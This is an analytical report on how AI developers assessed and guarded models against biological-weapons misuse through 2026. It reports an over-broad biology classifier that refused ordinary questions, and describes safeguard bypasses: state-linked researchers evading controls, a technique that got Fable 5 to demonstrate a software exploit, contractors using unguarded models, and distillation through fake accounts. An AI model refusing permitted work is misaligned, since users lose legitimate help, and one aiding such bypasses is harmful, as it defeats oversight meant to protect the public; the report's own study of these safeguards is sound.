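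Outside experts were wary of reading too much into the cases. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the diseases involved are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military involvement is not suspicious in itself either, since the United States military also pays for research on infections that threaten its troops. Koblentz accepted that the users' efforts to hide might indicate a secret programme, but they might equally come from scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. A second expert, who asked to remain anonymous, thought the users could be legitimate researchers seeking the help that American and European colleagues already get.

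To tell a weapons programme from ordinary research, Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publications, their institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Outsiders can't check any of this without the names. The authorities Anthropic informed may be able to, but they have not published a finding on these cases that settles them.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further than the evidence by stating that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reported more accurately that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate.

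Anthropic had much clearer evidence about conventional weapons. In one of six such cases, a group in Yemen used Claude to write software for a guided rocket, test-fired it, and returned within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. The case shows that people with clearly military aims use commercial models, and that their conversations can reveal both the aim and the result. None of the five biology cases includes comparable evidence.

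### The users the thresholds had in mind

Anthropic did not design its main safeguards to stop these scientists. The known-weapons threshold concerns people with basic technical training, and Anthropic describes the ASL-3 protections on Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on certain weapons tasks. The classifiers blocked the military institute's request because they covered its subject, whoever was asking. They let the toxin research through by design, since it dealt with new compounds that could become medicines as well as weapons.

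The users' training and resources are closer to those of the teams described in the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic had judged that none of the models it names in these cases had reached that threshold. It now says its 2025 tests "clearly showed" that models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

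The Sonnet 4 case comes closest to testing that judgement. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, and Anthropic estimated that the help was limited and "primarily clerical". But Anthropic also says that Claude helped to design studies, interpret data and decide which experiments to prioritise, which sounds like more than clerical work. The case is consistent with Anthropic's earlier judgement but does little to confirm it, because nobody knows how the project would have gone without Claude, and the estimate of Claude's help comes from Anthropic itself.

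Anthropic no longer offers the same reassurance about its newer models. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application for the state-associated laboratory, including its central hypothesis and experimental design. That must have saved the applicant a lot of time, but it does not show that Opus 5 supplied anything the applicant could not have worked out. The distinction matters because a model now crosses the novel-weapons threshold only if it can replace a scarce specialist. Similar help to a weapons programme would have been relevant under the 2025 definition but would count for little under the current one.

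Neither threshold covers accidents. Anthropic warns that the kind of virus research in the Sonnet 4 case could lead to serious laboratory accidents. A model that helped well-meaning scientists do more of this research could increase that risk without bringing anyone closer to a weapon.

The cases do offer some support for precaution. A classifier of the kind Anthropic built for ASL-3 exposed the service the virologists used. Anthropic also lists threat intelligence, or investigating suspicious users, among its protections for ASL-3 models. The safeguards helped against people they were not designed to stop, although they did not keep those people away for long.

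Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot protect against skilled users because they cannot reliably detect a user's intent. It wants to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with catching and publishing the cases but objected that both efforts were voluntary. No American policy requires developers to assess their models for these biological risks. Inglesby told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in an interview for *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know the government is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks.

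### Poisons, weapons and ChatGPT

Press reports about OpenAI describe users who may be closer to the novices described in the known-weapons threshold. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation based on interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, among others. According to the investigation, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate", and the instructions were simple enough for a high school student.

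OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers cases to law enforcement when it finds a credible real-world danger. This reported misuse suggests that the concern about novices has some basis, because untrained people apparently do ask and have sometimes received accurate answers. It does not show how many of them were serious, and most poisons could not cause a catastrophe. Getting from an accurate answer to a working weapon also takes further work, as the laboratory trials showed.

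The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds, also citing the Journal, that OpenAI had rated GPT-5 high-risk because it could help people with limited education. OpenAI reportedly lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers. If so, the company relaxed its warning while evidence of misuse was coming in. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was treating its new models as High in biology, whether or not it had stopped doing so in between.

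OpenAI's February report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, summarised in Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), covers romance scams, influence operations and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. It describes a user who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. A refusal can keep a company's model out of an operation without preventing the operation, and OpenAI saw signs of this only because the user came back.

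### What an absence of attacks can show

Nobody has been caught using a model to build a catastrophic biological weapon. Sceptics could reasonably doubt that models are so useful to attackers, but part of the explanation is that companies see only some of what people do. A company cannot watch someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and a careful user may ask only questions that look harmless. Even on Anthropic's own systems, the biology classifiers were off for eleven months of conversations with contractors, The Next Web reported.

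Attempts are also rare for reasons unrelated to AI. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* notes that weapons of mass destruction have been expensive and complicated to build, while many other ways to cause havoc are cheap and simple. The database of terrorist attacks that sceptics cite contains 36 biological attacks in half a century, or about 0.7 a year. At that rate, the chance of a year without one is about 49%. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be 24%. So if a doubling and no change seemed equally likely beforehand, one year without an attack would only lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 33%.

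Catastrophic attacks are much rarer, so a year without one is even weaker evidence. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* years, its rate could be as high as 3/*n* a year (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). On their own, eighteen months without a catastrophic attack after the release of Opus 4 would therefore be compatible with a rate of two a year. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but the reasons come from other evidence.

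A count of incidents lags behind what models can do, because an attacker who began with a model released this year might need years to finish. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead breaks an attack into stages and estimates the risk using past bioterrorism cases, similar rare events in other fields, a survey of forecasters and interviews with experts. Such estimates are uncertain, but they can take account of a new ability before anyone has used it.

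The same caution applies to Anthropic's five cases. Anthropic chose them as illustrations, so nobody can use them to calculate how common such research is or whether trained scientists outnumber novices among dangerous users. In the survey that Bettelheim and Owens report, more than 100 national security experts still saw AI's chief threat as making weapons accessible to less skilled people and states, and the five cases are no reason to think them wrong. Anthropic concluded from the cases that researchers linked to hostile states often get around its controls to use Claude for work that could also serve a weapons programme. It did not take the cases as a sign that Claude was about to contribute to an attack.

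Anthropic's broader search could be more informative. It covered 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic did not say how many of the others concerned it. If it repeated the search with the same methods and published that number each time, outsiders could at least see whether the number was rising.

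## What crossing a threshold has changed in actual releases

A threshold guides a company's decisions only if the company would have handled a model differently after a different finding. No one can test this directly, but companies have now released enough models above their lower weapons thresholds for a rough comparison. They released some of those models to customers in very different ways after the same finding.

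| Release | Assessment of chemical and biological weapons ability | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | High, as a precaution | General release with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Known weapons: probably crossed. Novel weapons: not crossed | Access only for cyber defenders and providers of critical software |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | Known weapons: treated as crossed. Novel weapons: not crossed, but near the border | General release of Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked; Mythos 5 only for vetted users |
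| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, summer 2026) | Known weapons: treated as crossed. Novel weapons: not crossed | General release with narrower biology blocks |
| GPT-5.6 models (OpenAI, summer 2026) | High | General release with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) | Same as Opus 5, "with some uncertainty" about novel weapons | Same split as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | Warning that misuse could create dangerous weapons | Same split |
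| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | Biology tests by SecureBio before release | General release |

The findings on Mythos Preview come from *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the model's system card. Anthropic reported its findings on Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in those models' system cards.

### Release with safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic released, in some form, every one of these models that they treated as over the lower threshold, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. Neither company has said that it cancelled or postponed the release of a model in this group because of its weapons ability.

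A threshold can matter even if it doesn't delay a release. The frameworks require safeguards to be ready by the time of release, so a company that prepares early enough never has to delay. Preparation can take substantial staff time. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI had less time to change its plan for GPT-6.2 Astra in response to a weapons finding, because it received SecureBio's final report only four days before the release.

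A list of releases also leaves out models that companies decided not to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considers it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, has no plans to ship it, and has not run the full set of pre-release tests on it. Outsiders learned of it only from the August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz offers several plausible reasons for keeping it internal: it might be specialised for Anthropic's own work, too dangerous to sell, or likely to help rivals move faster. Anthropic has not singled out weapons knowledge as a reason, and no company is known to have withheld a model for that reason alone.

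The higher thresholds, which require more demanding responses, are untested because neither company has announced that a model crossed one for weapons. The record so far shows that companies will add safeguards they find manageable, but not whether a weapons finding would ever make a company stop.

### The same finding with different results

The formal verdict cannot explain why Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Opus 5 differently, because all three received the same one: above the known-weapons threshold and below the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic put Opus 5 on general sale with its standard weapons classifiers, sold Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked, and gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that defend software.

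The verdict set a minimum. Anthropic says it has put its ASL-3 classifiers, which block a narrow set of weapons requests, on all its recent frontier models. Anything beyond that was a matter of judgement. The policy had already moved towards judgement by the time Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, the first model it evaluated under version 3.0. *Section 2*, another part of the same outside notes, describes the change as less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk.

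Fable 5 is the clearest example of a developer adding most of the safeguards for a threshold it didn't think the model had crossed. Anthropic decided that the underlying model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but thought that substituting for world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". It then added classifiers covering advanced biological research. Its policy calls for much the same response once a model has crossed the threshold, with protections at least as strong as ASL-3 applied to more kinds of use.

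Anthropic says that if it already has the safeguards a threshold would require, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed that threshold, because the answer matters less to the overall risk. This is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but it is less useful to governments and other companies, which might want to know whether a model has crossed the threshold regardless of what Anthropic has done about it.

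Mowshowitz now expects leading companies to change a threshold, or otherwise ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. If a model falls short of the threshold but is plainly risky, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions, but he would still like them to honour a threshold even when they believe the case should not count, because a company in a hurry to release can always find a rationalisation.

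Thresholds can still usefully influence a release by determining what evaluators test, even when the finding on whether a model crossed one makes little difference. Anthropic would have had less reason to commission the planning exercises and sequence-design tasks that made it worry about Mythos 5 if its policy had not required it to test for novel-weapons ability.

### How far cyberattacks drove the limits

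The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic assesses them under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and in September it placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of that framework's cyberattack risk categories. Yet access to the Mythos models depended more on their cyber ability than on any finding about weapons.

The evidence that Anthropic restricted a model mainly because of cyber risk, rather than biological risk, is strongest for Mythos Preview. Anthropic rated the model's weapons risk no higher than that of models it sold to everyone. It gave access to cyber defenders and providers of critical software through a programme called Project Glasswing, and it would have had no reason to choose them if it were worried mainly about biology. When it announced the programme in April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar abilities to all its users once it had safeguards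 that could reliably prevent misuse.

By June Anthropic believed it had them. Mythos 5 went to the same partners, whom Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Fable 5. Concerns about biology separately influenced this release. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was no longer certain its narrow block on weapons questions was enough, because well-resourced groups might want the model for high-risk research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. If cyberattacks had been the only concern, Anthropic could have left the biology blocks as they were.

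The one interruption to sales of these models also concerned cyberattacks. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security without giving details, and the company understood the reason to be a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

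Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and reported that several weaker ones found the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more ordinary coding requests. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

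Anthropic has a stake in that account, and the government did not give its reasons in the order. But nobody involved cited a capability threshold. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, because no developer can prevent every bypass. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

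OpenAI's training pause in August, over an unreleased version of Astra, was also about cyberattacks. So the two strongest interventions of the summer came from a field where evaluators can watch a model succeed at the dangerous task, whereas in biology they have to infer that it could.

### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic can sell them as different products because much of the protection comes from classifiers outside the model that scan requests and answers. When one of Fable 5's classifiers detects a covered subject, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

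In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to the weaker model is automatic and the user gets a notice. Companies that build software on Fable 5 get a blocked request and a stated reason by default, but can choose to have the weaker model respond instead. At launch, Anthropic expected fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, Fable 5 performs essentially as well as Mythos 5.

Anthropic turns off only the classifiers that interfere with a vetted user's work. The cyber defenders in Project Glasswing got a version of Mythos without the cyber blocks. For biologists, Anthropic planned a version that lifted the limits on biology and chemistry but kept those on cyberattacks. The name "Mythos" therefore covers more than one set of permissions.

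Anthropic launched the biologists' programme in partnership with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the first participants had joined by September and that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. By November, organisations in biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

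Scientists outside the programme may be missing out on substantial help with their research. In one project, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, a common early step in developing a drug. Outside laboratories made the designs and nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. A biologist using Fable 5.1 for the same kind of work would be redirected to an Opus model.

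Someone who asks Fable 5 a dual-use question (one with both beneficial and harmful applications) still gets help from the fallback model, which Anthropic also treats as above the known-weapons threshold. The fallback model's own classifiers should stop the most dangerous requests. For everything else, switching models protects only to the extent that the fallback is less capable, and that gap changes whenever Anthropic upgrades the fallback. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 scored 56% at its launch and Opus 4.8, then the fallback, scored 47%. Opus 5 has since replaced Opus 4.8 and scores about as well as Mythos 5, so the switch now makes almost no difference on this test. Anthropic maintains that Opus 5 still can't give a malicious user as much help as Mythos 5. That may well be right, since a virology exam is weak evidence of how much a model can help with long research projects.

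The arrangement also depends on nobody stealing the weights. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security controls and acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards. It did not think such states were prioritizing this. It judged the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its earlier models, "with significant uncertainty".

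### The change to Fable 5's biology blocks

The first version of the biology classifier flagged far more than dangerous research. *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". People complained that ordinary questions triggered the classifier and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

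Anthropic had expected this because it had deliberately set the classifier to block requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, describing harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new examples.

Anthropic put the new version into use on 6 August 2026 and reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms or explain biology for a course, and health professionals get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

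In August, Anthropic said the new classifier had reduced all biology-related fallbacks across its products by 85%. About a month later it described the same improvement as 85% fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower claim. Both figures measure how much less often the classifier interrupts users. If the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests a day, ten of them dangerous, an 85% cut would leave 150, and the reduction would be safe only if those 150 still included the ten. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no rate in the announcement.

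No threshold finding changed in August. Anthropic still believed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. It could relax the blocks because it had improved the classifier and because its policy had never required blocks that broad. The narrower weapons classifiers, which the policy does require, stayed in place. Relaxing a precaution that turns out to be too blunt is reasonable, but the most restrictive biology safeguard Anthropic has put on a public model was one it could set and loosen at its own discretion.

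### Contractors without the classifiers

A week later, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that even the required classifiers had not covered the work of contractors who give feedback on its models. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

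To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content.

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| Of these, from Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From exercises in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random 30 from the testing exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both good and bad uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

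That is fairly reassuring about obvious misuse, but the sample of 30 is small. Even if about 35 of the 378 testing transcripts had been a cover for something worse, staff would have had about a 5% chance of picking 30 innocent ones. A more serious limitation is that Sonnet 5 was looking for content that appeared harmful. The scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases sent requests that looked like ordinary research, and a skilled contractor could have done the same.

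As a result, Anthropic raised its estimate of past risk. In February it had described the risk from its models as very low, without considering the contractors' platforms. It now says the risk at that time was low. (The same report also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, for unrelated reasons.) "Very low" and "low" have no published numerical definitions, so the size of the change is unclear. Perhaps more importantly, Anthropic said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

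It described a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was otherwise offering only to organisations it had selected. They had access to it for about two weeks, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took the model's weights.

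The threshold had led Anthropic to activate the safeguards in May 2025, so neither incident was a failure of the threshold itself. But the company took almost a year to discover that the safeguards did not cover all of its own operations. Outsiders could not have learned this from the Opus 4 system card, and Anthropic apparently did not know it when it wrote the February report. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the problem, which it says it did partly to prompt other developers to look for similar gaps.

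### When similar abilities can be downloaded

All of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without classifiers, vetting or records. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American ones.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Moonshot had released the model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November.

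Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of its model's training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). An open-weight developer can take this precaution, and unlike a classifier, the protection goes with the weights when someone downloads them. The reduction was modest, though, and the new model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

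That precaution concerned cyberattacks. On biology, Reflection AI's small planning trial included the earlier Kimi K3 but could not show how much the model helped novices. To judge whether K3.1 Pro would cross Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, outsiders would need results for the downloadable version on the same tests Anthropic gives Claude.

In the meantime, general ability is a rough guide. An open model only some months behind the leaders of December 2026 is well beyond Opus 4 in most respects. Unless its developer removed the relevant biology knowledge, it probably gives a beginner at least as much help as Opus 4, which caused the first alarm. If so, the safeguards on Opus 4 no longer keep that level of help from anyone who can run an open model.

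The safeguards delayed attackers' access to dangerous abilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that unguarded access to a certain level of ability adds 0.2 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and that an open model reaches that level six months after the first guarded one. The safeguards would then avoid 0.1 percentage points of risk in total. If nobody ever published an equivalent model, they would avoid 0.2 points every year. When companies reached the next level, safeguards on the new model would provide another six months' delay, so attackers would eventually gain each level of ability but stay six months behind.

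Six months of warning can be valuable if somebody acts on it. A government that learned in June 2026 that a model was near the border of the novel-weapons threshold could assume that a similar model would eventually be available to download, and could tighten DNA synthesis screening or prepare vaccines before then. The announcement is more useful than the safeguard for this kind of preparation, because it is evidence about the whole industry's future models. It also matters more if the announcement is vague, because nobody else can give the warning until the open model is released.

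Companies partly control the lag. Developers can train a new model on large numbers of answers from a better one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says others have used thousands of fake accounts to do this to Claude, and it has added classifiers to Fable 5 to detect distillation. The biology blocks may also help, because a rival cannot copy answers that Fable 5 never gives. A developer could still reach the same abilities through its own research.

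A safeguard on one company's model also does nothing about other models that have already caught up. When Anthropic checked the software flaws that led to the June export controls, Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, was one of the models that found them. The government's order kept Fable 5 from Anthropic's customers for 18 days but did not affect Kimi users.
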